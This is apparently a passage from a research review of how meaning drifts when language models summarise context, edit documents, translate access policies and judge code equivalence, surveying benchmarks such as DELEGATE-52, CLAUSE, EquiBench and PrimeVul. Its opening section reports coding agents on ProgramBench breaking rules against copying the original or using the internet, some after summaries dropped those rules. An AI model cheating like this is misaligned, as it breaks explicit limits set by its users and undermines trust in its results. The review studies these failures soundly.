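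The 81% and ConPact's 17% partly measure different things, because ConPact leaves out requirements about what to build, which summaries keep best. In the real sessions, about 64% of instructions about conduct survived. The rest of the gap may arise because the real sessions used better summarisers and because ConPact states each condition only once, at the start of a very long history.

Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. Three rules forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. Although the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex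 omitted 2.73. Summarising more often made little difference to the benchmark scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the loss of the rules could not be detected from the scores.

It is much less clear whether the missing rules led to cheating. Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, and in ten of them the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain it. The paper's main text makes the same claim about its runs in general, but its detailed counts contradict this for the two GPT models. In only one of their 21 cheating runs did the cheating begin before compaction, and in 15 it began after a summary had dropped the relevant rule. Even this is weak evidence that lost rules led to cheating, because these models' summaries dropped most of the rules nearly every time.

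A more careful test excludes runs that had already cheated and follows each rule from one compaction to the next. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) after a summary dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) after a summary kept it. Among constraints that became relevant again in the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Violations were more common after a drop in both settings, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance. Violations were also far rarer on ProgramBench than in the simulated workplaces, where Ying and colleagues ensured that every agent would have a chance to break the missing rule. In the real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again.

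## Changes of meaning in edited documents, contracts and policies

An edit should change only what the user asked to change. This is hard to check in a document, because nobody can run a ledger or a contract on test inputs the way a programmer runs code. One way to check is to ask a model for an edit and then ask it to reverse that edit. Doing both perfectly would restore the original, so any difference in meaning is something the model lost or changed.

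Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 on this idea.

### One round trip with a ledger

One of the documents in DELEGATE-52 is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. It then receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. Suppose, to keep the example small, that the ledger has only four entries and comes back like this:

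| Date | Category | Entry | Original | After the round trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March | Travel | Train tickets | $84 | $84 |
| 5 March | Food | Pizza | $120 | $120 |
| 9 March | Travel | Bus hire | $310 | $301 |
| 11 March | Supplies | Cables | $45 | $45 |

The new ledger has the right number of entries in the right order, and $301 is a plausible price for hiring a bus, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the ledger with the original. If the score were the share of entries that came back intact, this round trip would score 75%.

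Round trips can follow one another, because each should end where it began. Let s be the original document and ŝₙ the document after n round trips. A function sim compares the meaning of two documents and returns 1 if they match and a lower number, down to 0, if they don't. The reconstruction score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ_(k/2))

The division by two accounts for the two edits in each round trip, so RS@20 compares the original with the result of ten round trips. Each edit takes place in a new session that gives the model the current files but none of the earlier versions.

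Laban and colleagues wrote a different similarity measure for each kind of document. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares each group with the original. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%. A recipe that lost all its tips and nothing else would therefore score 80%, regardless of what share of the words the tips made up.

### Losses over 20 edits

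The benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including subtitles, crystallography, textile patterns and Python code. It uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, each with five to ten reversible edits. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unneeded files, as it might in an office. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table gives the scores of five, along with the share of test sequences in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

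| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Sequences with a large drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

If GPT-5.4 had lost the same proportion of its score on every round trip as it did on the first, its score would have fallen to about 56%, not 71.5%. Most round trips returned the document nearly intact, and a few large failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. Almost half of GPT-5.4's sequences had no such failure. A user who checks the first few edits and finds them perfect therefore has little assurance about the next one.

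Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into content they kept, as in the bus entry above. Such errors are closer to semantic drift, because counting the entries wouldn't reveal them. Reorganising a whole document, such as by splitting and merging files, caused more damage than local changes to the text.

Scores also fell as documents and editing sequences got longer. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% with 1,000-token documents and 59.9% with 10,000-token documents. After 100 edits it scored 58.7%, although by then it was repeating earlier edits.

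Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. The Python result is compatible with the finding that security flaws built up when models repeatedly revised code, because the prompts in that work asked for lasting changes, while the edits here only had to be undone.

The newest GPT model in the test, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 that Laban and colleagues tested.

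### Objections to the test

A coding agent doesn't normally retype a whole file to change one line. Laban and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with four models that could read files, write files and run Python code. All four did worse with the tools, by about six points on average, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the user simonw objected that reading a file and writing it out again is the same risky operation with an extra step. Commercial coding agents have commands that replace one piece of text and leave the rest alone. The models could have done this by running Python code, but GPT-5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10%. Another commenter, who develops coding agents, doubted that replacement commands make edits more accurate than rewriting the file. Nobody has compared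 the two methods on DELEGATE-52, so the tool result applies only to the paper's simple set-up.

*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response from Microsoft, where the three researchers work, accepts much of this. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and adds that products can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. Commenters also pointed out that the study has no human baseline, and a person who had to retype a ledger 20 times would make mistakes too.

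The score can also miss errors because it covers two edits together. Suppose the model puts the bus hire in the food file but copies the entry correctly. Merging the files by date returns it to its proper place, and the round trip scores 100% even though the split was wrong. A model could also score well by doing only part of what the user asked. Laban and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.4 review 12,409 individual edits. It classified 93.8% as full or partial attempts at the task, but 16.7% were only partial. Partial attempts are usually easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

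*WordInferBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for editing Word documents, avoids this problem by checking separately whether the agent made the required change and whether everything else stayed the same. A document passes only if no other object that the program can compare has changed. These checks require a correct version of every edited document, which the round-trip method was designed to do without.

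### Why overall similarity misleads

Writing 52 comparison functions is a lot of work, and it would be much easier to use one general measure of similarity. Laban and colleagues use a recipe to show why this fails. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g ruins the dish, while changing it to 0.2 kg makes no difference. A measure that counts changed characters ranks these the wrong way round:

| Change | Characters to edit | Effect on the recipe |
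| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 g to 800 g | 1 | Four times as much butter |
| 200 g to 0.2 kg | 4 | None |

In a recipe of 2,000 characters, the ruined version would be 99.95% identical to the original and the harmless one 99.8%. Both similarity scores are high, but the ruined version's is higher.

Other general measures compare meaning more directly. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Two versions of a recipe therefore get similar lists even if they call for different amounts of butter. A language model can also rate from 0 to 100 how close two documents are in meaning.

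The researchers compared several such measures with their own domain-specific scores on 9,851 results from the experiment. The best was a GPT-5.4 judge, whose ratings had a rank correlation of 0.634 with those scores, where 1 would mean identical ordering. But many of the results were easy to judge because the model had returned a document that was obviously too short or too long. Among the roughly 4,600 results whose length was within 20% of the original, GPT-5.4's correlation fell to 0.474, and measures based on matching text reached about 0.40.

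Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 40% for all the results together and 22% for the harder ones. The paper's headline figure of at most 25% refers only to the harder results.

The text-matching measures gave low ratings to harmless rewording. The embeddings and the model judges gave high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, which is the worse mistake when looking for semantic drift.

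These correlations don't show that GPT-5.4 is unable to notice the butter. It had to rate a document of several thousand tokens with a single number, and might have done better if asked to list every quantity that had changed. Some of the disagreement may come from the weights in the domain-specific scores, since a judge could reasonably think that the tips should count for less than 20% of the score.

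### Small discrepancies in contracts

Omitting one clause from a contract can greatly increase a party's liability. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a dispute over the construction of a casino. The contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, the indirect losses that follow from a breach, and the builder was liable for $14.5 million, more than 20 times its fee.

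Their benchmark, CLAUSE, contains more than 7,500 altered versions of real contracts, with 23,955 changes in all. A language model made the changes, which are of five kinds:

| Kind of change | What the model did |
| --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | Made clear wording vague |
| Omission | Removed a necessary term or piece of information |
| Misaligned terminology | Used a defined term inconsistently |
| Structural flaw | Broke a cross-reference or the order of clauses |
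| Inconsistency | Made two statements contradict each other |

In each kind, the altered text conflicts either with another part of the contract or with the law, which makes ten types.

A Gemini model checked every change against the related clauses or legal sources, and the researchers kept only those it rated as strong contradictions. Three specialists in language processing then reviewed 13,275 changes and accepted 98.6% of them, with almost perfect agreement. They weren't lawyers, and the one legal expert in the validation reviewed the categories, not the individual changes. So the contradictions are probably real, but it is less certain that a lawyer would consider all of them important.

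In the simplest task, a model had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The next table shows results for omissions that conflict with the rest of the contract, in contracts from CUAD, one of the benchmark's two sources. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Flagged altered contracts | Flagged unaltered contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
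| GPT-4o-mini | 33.7% | 49% | about 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0% | 72% | about 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8% | 96% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.4% | 68% | about 88% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to find nearly every omission, but it also flagged nearly every unaltered contract. About half of the contracts were unaltered, so it was about as accurate as random guessing. Results for the other types of change were similar. The highest accuracy on any type of change to CUAD contracts was 54.7%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash on structural flaws within the contract.

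Some of the false alarms may have identified real flaws, since "unaltered" contracts have no planted discrepancies but can still contain vague terms and broken references. These existing flaws can't explain why two of the models flagged unaltered contracts much more often than altered ones. On structural flaws that conflict with the law, Llama's accuracy was 9.2%, which is so far below chance that it suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

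It is also unclear which ability the task measures. Roy Choudhury and colleagues write that the models received both the original and the altered documents, which could mean side by side or in separate prompts. An ordinary file-comparison tool would have found every change if the documents were side by side, whereas with separate prompts the model had to find a flaw in a single document, which is much harder.

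A harder task required the model to quote the altered passage, explain what was wrong with it and, where relevant, name the law it broke. A quotation counted as correct if it shared a sentence with the planted change. Roy Choudhury and colleagues found that the models were even worse at justifying a discrepancy legally than at detecting one. Language models graded these answers too, and one of the graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the four models tested. All four are now old, and three were small and inexpensive even when new.

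### A payment rule that loses its hours

Some written rules end up as code. A company may write down who can see or change what, then have someone translate the document into a policy language that its software enforces. The written rule is the original, and any drift in meaning happens during the translation.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example in Cedar, one of these languages. Nobody but a finance manager may issue a payment, and never outside business hours. The invoice must also have been approved, but this last requirement doesn't apply if the manager is on the corporate network. A translator might turn the exception into a rule of its own:

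```
permit if finance manager
       and business hours
       and invoice approved

permit if finance manager
       and corporate network
```

Cedar allows a request if any `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. The exception was supposed to lift only the requirement for approval. As a separate rule, it lifts the restriction on hours too. The table compares the written rule with this code for five requests from a finance manager:

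| Time | Corporate network | Invoice approved | Written rule | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00 | No | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| 14:00 | Yes | No | Allow | Allow |
| 14:00 | No | No | Deny | Deny |
| 22:00 | No | Yes | Deny | Deny |
| 22:00 | Yes | Yes | Deny | Allow |

The first four rows make a sensible test suite, with one request for normal use, one for the exception and one for each restriction. The code passes all four and fails only when the exception and the restriction on hours apply together. The rule depends on four yes-or-no facts (the three in the table and whether the person is a finance manager), and the code is wrong on two of the 16 combinations. One fix is to add a rule that forbids every payment outside business hours, because in Cedar a `forbid` always overrides a `permit`.

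Cedar is simple enough that a solver can compare policies exactly, without sampling requests. Zhou and colleagues used this to test models on 375 written requirements. Each requirement came with checks for access that the policy must grant and access that it must not grant.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies that were valid Cedar | 97.9% | 100% |
| Policies that passed every check | 33.6% | 30.7% |
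| Failed checks for too much access | 35.7% | 39.6% |
| Failed checks for too little access | 20.3% | 12.4% |

Both models wrote valid code almost every time, but about two-thirds of their policies were wrong in some way, most often by allowing too much. These mistakes are less likely to be discovered than ones that wrongly shut users out, because few users complain about access they shouldn't have.

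The models had one attempt and no feedback, and the requirements deliberately combined restrictions with exceptions. A system built on GPT-5.5 wrote the checks, and people reviewed only a sample of them, so some failures may be disagreements about what the requirement meant. Such disagreements probably don't explain all the failures, because GPT-5.5 itself passed every check for only 38.1% of the requirements.

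### Which conditions go missing

SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, a trade report on this problem, relies on an interview with Vatsal Gupta, a security engineer at Apple. Gupta describes models that omit prohibitions, leave out conditions such as region, ownership or time, and invent attributes that the company's systems don't have. The report gives no figures. Gupta also co-wrote a study on the same subject.

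Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate 372 written rules into Rego, another policy language. With a single plain prompt, the model produced code for only 77 of them. All 77 compiled, but many had lost part of the rule:

| What the written rule contained | Rules | Translations that kept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
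| A prohibition | 8 | 3 |
| An ownership condition, such as "their own records" | 5 | 2 |
| A status condition, such as "pending" | 9 | 5 |

The table supports Gupta's account of missing conditions and prohibitions, though 22 rules are far too few to estimate a rate. It doesn't support the claim about invented attributes, since Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found none in the 77 translations. The missing prohibitions may be less serious than they look, because the code typically denied requests by default, so the forbidden action stayed blocked unless another rule allowed it.

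Rules with more conditions seem to be harder to translate. *Reparo* (2026) had models write access policies from the contents of software projects and compared the policies' decisions with separately generated tests. Agreement was 98–100% in the language OpenFGA, where most test cases depended on at most one condition. It was 82–87% in Cedar and 76–80% in Rego, where more than a third of the cases depended on six or more. The languages also differ in other ways, so the number of conditions may not be the only cause.

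Models sometimes do much better. *AutoCedar* (2026) cites an earlier round-trip experiment in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced policies equivalent to the originals 93.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for other models.

A condition can also be lost even when the model has interpreted it correctly. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes loading translated policies into the Policy Machine, a system from the US standards agency NIST that can't check conditions and so applies conditional permissions at all times. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) granted more access than the written policy allowed. Conditional prohibitions also became permanent, which can block access that the policy allows but can't grant extra access.

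## Judging whether two programs do the same thing

A solver can compare two Cedar policies exactly, but no tool can do this for every pair of ordinary programs. Developers can instead show a language model both programs and ask whether they behave the same on every permitted input, a task researchers call equivalence checking.

A model comparing two programs can miss a real difference or raise a false alarm by calling equivalent programs different. Only a missed difference lets drift through. After a false alarm, someone spends time on a harmless edit or discards it, but the program in use still behaves as it should. Frequent false alarms do indirect harm, though, because people stop reading the warnings.

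### A loop that stops one item early

This function returns the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for i in range(1, len(items)):
        if items[i] > best:
            best = items[i]
    return best
```

Python numbers the items from 0, and `range(a, b)` stops just before b, so a loop over `range(1, len(items))` visits every item after the first. One small edit would change the range to `range(0, len(items))`, and another would change it to `range(1, len(items) - 1)`.

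| List | Original | Starts at 0 | Ends one item early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [7] | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| [3, 9, 4] | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| [9, 4, 9] | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| [3, 4, 9] | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Starting at 0 is harmless. The loop now also compares the first item with itself, but no number is larger than itself, so `best` stays the same. This argument holds for every list, which is necessary for judging the two programs equivalent.

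Ending the loop early changes the result exactly when a list has at least two items and the last is larger than all the others. After each step, `best` holds the largest item so far, so the original loop finishes with the largest of all the items, while the revised loop leaves out the last one. One such list is enough to prove that the two versions differ, but random tests can easily miss the difference, because in a randomly ordered list of 100 different numbers, the last is the largest only 1% of the time.

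The verdict also depends on which inputs are allowed. If every list consists of positive numbers followed by a 0 that marks the end, the last item never matters and both edits are harmless.

### Accuracy on six kinds of pairs

*EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages. Each of the six categories has 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs, so random guessing scores about 50%.

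| Category | How the two equivalent versions differ | Average score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | A compiler tool removed code that has no effect | 49.0% | 76.2% |
| CUDA, for graphics chips | A compiler arranged the same calculation in another way | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| x86-64 processor instructions | A search program found another sequence and proved it equivalent | 66.7% | 84.5% |
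| Python, algorithms | Two people solved the same contest problem | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Python, names | A tool renamed the variables | 78.1% | 96.5% |
| Python, both | Both the algorithm and the names differ | 68.5% | 88.5% |

To make pairs of programs that behave differently, the researchers removed C code that had an effect, paired CUDA programs that do unrelated calculations, kept instruction sequences that failed a test, or paired an accepted contest solution with a rejected one. The CUDA pairs are unlike semantic drift, which leaves most of the behaviour unchanged.

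The C pairs are closer to semantic drift. In one, the original program sets a variable only if two memory addresses are equal, which they never are because they belong to separate variables. The other version replaces the comparison with `true`, so the assignment always runs. To see the difference, a model has to work out that the original condition can never hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 38.5% of the C pairs right. Guessing would almost never do that badly on 400 pairs, so the model probably relied on a misleading cue.

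One such cue is how similar the programs look, which Wei and colleagues measured with Moss, a plagiarism detector. Models tended to call similar-looking programs equivalent and dissimilar ones inequivalent, so as similarity rose, they did better on equivalent pairs and worse on inequivalent ones. In the CUDA and x86-64 categories, where the equivalent versions look very different, most of the errors were equivalent pairs judged inequivalent. But a revision that has lost one check usually looks almost identical to the original, so a model relying on appearance would miss the change.

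Showing four models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step changed their overall scores by at most 2.5 points. Using newer models brought much larger gains. GPT-4o's November 2024 version scored 65.0%, while o4-mini, from April 2025, scored 82.3%, the best result in the study. These scores are too old to show what current models can do.

### Small breaks in identical programs

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built a benchmark called CETBench from Python contest solutions. They applied one to five edits to each pair, drawn from seven types. Each type has a harmless form and a harmful one:

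| Type | Harmless form | Harmful form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap if and else | Reverse the condition and swap the two blocks | Reverse only the condition |
| Change the loop | Turn a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop | Make a mistake in the new loop, such as a faulty counter update |
| Flip the condition | Rewrite `a < b` as "not `a >= b`" | Replace `a < b` with `a >= b` |
| Rename a variable | Rename it everywhere | Rename it in only some places |
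| Invert a true-or-false variable | Invert its first value and every later use | Invert only its first value |
| Reorder statements | Swap two that don't affect each other | Swap two where one depends on the other |
| Reformat an expression | Store part of it in a temporary variable | Do the same but change the result |

The researchers ran the problem's tests to check each edit, and kept a harmful one only if it made at least one test fail. Some pairs began as two identical copies of a correct program, which makes them the closest to drift. Oza and colleagues report these results for them:

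| Model | Caught harmful edits | Accepted harmless edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 90.5% |

The small DeepSeek model labeled nearly every pair equivalent. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, missed only 14 of the 200 harmful pairs, but it raised more false alarms. It also rejected nearly half of the pairs of different correct solutions written by two people, even before the researchers edited them.

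GPT-4o lost accuracy on every type of edit except renaming. A variable with two names may be easier to spot than a wrong comparison. When the researchers left renaming out, GPT-4o caught 75.5% of the harmful edits to identical programs. When they included renaming and prompted the model to reason step by step, it caught 65.5%. The written reasoning also showed that some correct verdicts had wrong explanations. When two solutions used different algorithms and one also contained a harmful edit, models often cited the algorithms as the reason for their verdict and ignored the edit.

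Fine-tuning the small models, or training them further on examples of the task, made them much better at catching harmful edits to identical programs. DeepSeek-Coder's detection rate rose from 0% to 89%, and Qwen's from 30.5% to 82.7%. Both still accepted more than 90% of the harmless edits. But they did much worse on mistakes that people had made. Given a correct and an incorrect human solution with only harmless edits added, each fine-tuned model noticed the difference in about 39% of pairs. Qwen had noticed it in 47.6% before fine-tuning, so its training seems to have taught it to recognise the planted edits more than to compare behaviour in general.

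### Newer models and human-written programs

SeqCoBench, an early benchmark for this task, uses short Python functions with small edits. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2025) found in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* that language models did barely better on it than classical methods that match text. That result is out of date. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* that o4-mini judged 97% of a 500-pair sample correctly.

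Their own benchmark, PolyHuman, pairs contest solutions that people wrote in C++, Java or Python, sometimes in two different languages. o4-mini recognised 80–85% of equivalent pairs and 83–93% of different ones, depending on the languages. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of different pairs it judged equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%, and the share of equivalent pairs it judged different rose from 17% to 46%.

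Suppose a team used such a model to review 1,000 refactorings that had passed their tests, and 70 of them had drifted, in line with the 7% estimated from Dristi and Dwyer's results. At o4-mini's rates on Python pairs, the model would catch 65 of the 70 but also flag 186 of the 930 harmless changes, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because a refactoring usually resembles the original more than two separately written programs resemble each other.

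o4-mini's answers were also inconsistent, changing on 18% of 900 program pairs when Sun and colleagues asked about each pair three times. They then gave 81 pairs that o4-mini usually got wrong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three models failed on 24 of them.

Some of these failures may be correct answers. The researchers analysed 72 cases in detail and found a problem with the benchmark's answer in 17. PolyHuman labels two solutions equivalent if both pass the contest's tests, so its labels can be wrong when the tests miss a difference.

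### Proving that two programs agree

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested models from late 2026 on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages. One language uses unfamiliar symbols for operations such as addition. The other also reverses conditions, so that a `while` loop runs as long as its condition is false. Each model had to judge whether the programs were equivalent and write a proof that software could check step by step.

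| Model | Correct verdicts | Valid proofs at the first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% |

Some proofs failed because of their format; 58 of Opus 5.5's 200 first attempts were malformed. But a correct verdict could also come with a faulty argument. In one pair, two versions of a graphics program process a row of pixels. The original resets its working variables at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent but argued that these variables had the same values in both versions at the start of every round of the outer loop. In a sample run, one of them was 0 in the original and 5 in the optimised version at the start of the second round. The final results still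 agreed because the optimised version reset the variable before using it.

Since every pair was equivalent, a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100% on the verdicts. The experiment therefore can't show how often these models miss a difference between whole programs. The nearest evidence comes from a separate test in which the models judged individual steps from their own proofs. They accepted 27 of the 411 steps that the solver had found false, or 6.6%.

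### Tests for code that has changed

Haroon and colleagues used a more indirect method. They edited programs from CodeNet, a public collection of contest solutions, and asked eight models to write tests that the edited programs would pass. Each model saw only the edited version of a program.

One program reads a number n, then n strings, and counts how many different strings there are. The researchers changed its loop from `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so it ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that supplies ten different strings and expects the answer 10, but the edited program prints 9.

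| | Original program | Only the surface changed | Behaviour changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests that pass | 100% | 78.9% | 66.5% |
| Branches the tests reach | 76.1% | 69.2% | 60.6% |

The first figure is 100% because the researchers kept only programs that passed all the model's original tests. If the model had written tests for the same programs again, some might have failed, so part of the drop to 78.9% could have happened without any edit. The further drop to 66.5% is better evidence that changed behaviour itself causes the model trouble.

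Of the 23,977 tests that failed after a change of behaviour, 99% passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on code they remembered from training. The models may also have inferred what the program was for, since a program that asks for n strings and ignores the last one looks like a mistake. Both explanations predict that the failing tests would pass on the original, but repeating the experiment with programs written after the models' training could help distinguish them.

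The researchers count these failing tests as errors because their edits represent intended changes. If someone had shortened the loop by accident, a test expecting 10 would have exposed the drift.

### Finding an input that exposes a fault

Models can also look for such inputs. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, gave 12 models 173 faulty programs that language models had written for contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The model received the problem and the program but no correct version to compare it with, so it had to find a flaw rather than notice a change. To prove the fault, it had to supply a valid input and the correct output for it.

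When the researchers told the models that the program was faulty, 86.4% of the inputs the models wrote were valid, but only 63.8% exposed the fault, and 61.3% both exposed it and came with the correct output. Without that information, the models recognised 71.4% of the programs as faulty and wrote a complete fault-exposing test for 49.9%.

The next table compares this with how often some of the models could solve the problems themselves:

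| Model | Solved the problem | Recognised the fault | Also wrote an exposing test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 80.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 82.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 83.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 78.6% | 69.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most problems but exposed the fewest faults of the models in the table, while Sonnet 4.6 solved the fewest problems and exposed the second most faults. A model that is good at writing code therefore isn't necessarily good at finding faults in it. These models all date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

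Silently drifted programs pass all their tests, so they could be harder to detect than these faulty programs, each of which failed at least 10% of the official tests. The recognition scores don't measure false alarms, since all 173 programs were faulty. The exposing test is a stricter measure because the researchers ran each test and counted it only if the faulty program failed and an accepted solution passed.

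## Telling a vulnerable function from its patched version

When developers fix a security flaw, the project's history keeps both the faulty function and the corrected one. The two versions, called a vulnerable-patched pair, are usually almost identical. Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, used 432 test pairs from Linux, and in 45% of them the fix had changed only one or two lines. One fix added `|| set->dead` to an existing condition, which stops the function from working on objects that are no longer valid. Read from patched to vulnerable, such a pair looks much like semantic drift, because a condition disappears and the function still does its ordinary job.

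The usual test gives a model one function at a time to classify as vulnerable or not. The model isn't told that another version exists, so the test measures skill at finding flaws rather than noticing changes. But comparing the model's answers for the vulnerable and patched versions shows whether the fix changed its verdict. A model that flags every function that copies memory will catch many vulnerable ones, but it will also flag their patched versions, which still copy memory.

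### Scoring the two answers together

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced this way of scoring with a dataset called PrimeVul. Smaller collections of pairs already existed. PrimeVul has 5,480 pairs of C and C++ functions, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. Each pair has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version |
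| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Flagged | Cleared |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged |

The pair-correct rate is the share of pairs with the first outcome.

Ding and colleagues wanted a stricter measure because the usual ones made weak detectors look good. PrimeVul's full test set, which also includes functions outside the pairs, has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 others, so a program that labeled every function "not vulnerable" would be 97.3% accurate. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on PrimeVul, was 97.0% accurate. But it labeled both versions correctly in only 2.3% of the pairs, and labeled both "not vulnerable" in 88.3%.

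GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, had the best result in 2024. It classified both functions correctly in 12.9% of 564 pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. That rate alone doesn't support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even GPT-4 could not outperform guessing, because a model can score below a random guesser even when its answers depend on whether the function has been patched.

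### What a model can score without noticing the fix

Suppose a model flags any function with probability p, whichever version it sees, and decides about each function independently. To get a pair correct, it must flag the vulnerable version, with probability p, and clear the patched one, with probability 1 − p. A reversed pair requires the same two decisions the other way round. The four outcomes therefore have these probabilities:

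- correct: p(1 − p)
- reversed: p(1 − p)
- both flagged: p²
- both cleared: (1 − p)²

F1, the score that many studies report, combines two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half the functions in a set of pairs are vulnerable, so a model that ignores the fix has a precision of ½ and a recall of p. Substituting these values gives

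F1 = 2p / (1 + 2p)

| p | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 81% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 9% | 81% | 1% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.67 |

The last row describes a model that flags everything. With 100 pairs, it flags 200 functions and is right about 100 of them, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 0.67. It gets no pairs correct. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, UniXcoder, that came very close to this, with an F1 of 0.67 and 0.5% of pairs correct.

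A real model's answers for the two versions are correlated because the versions are nearly the same text. Suppose a model's answers depend only on the text the versions share, and it flags each function 90% of the time in half the pairs and 10% of the time in the other half. Overall it flags half the functions, as a coin flip would. But it gets only 9% of the pairs correct, compared with 25% for the coin flip, even though neither method detects the fix. Its reversed rate is also 9%.

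Subtracting the reversed rate from the pair-correct rate removes this problem. The result, called the net score, is zero for the coin, for the model that reacts only to shared text, and for every row in the table. The net score equals the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags minus the share of patched functions it flags. The first share is the pair-correct rate plus the both-flagged rate, and the second is the reversed rate plus the both-flagged rate, so the both-flagged rate cancels out.

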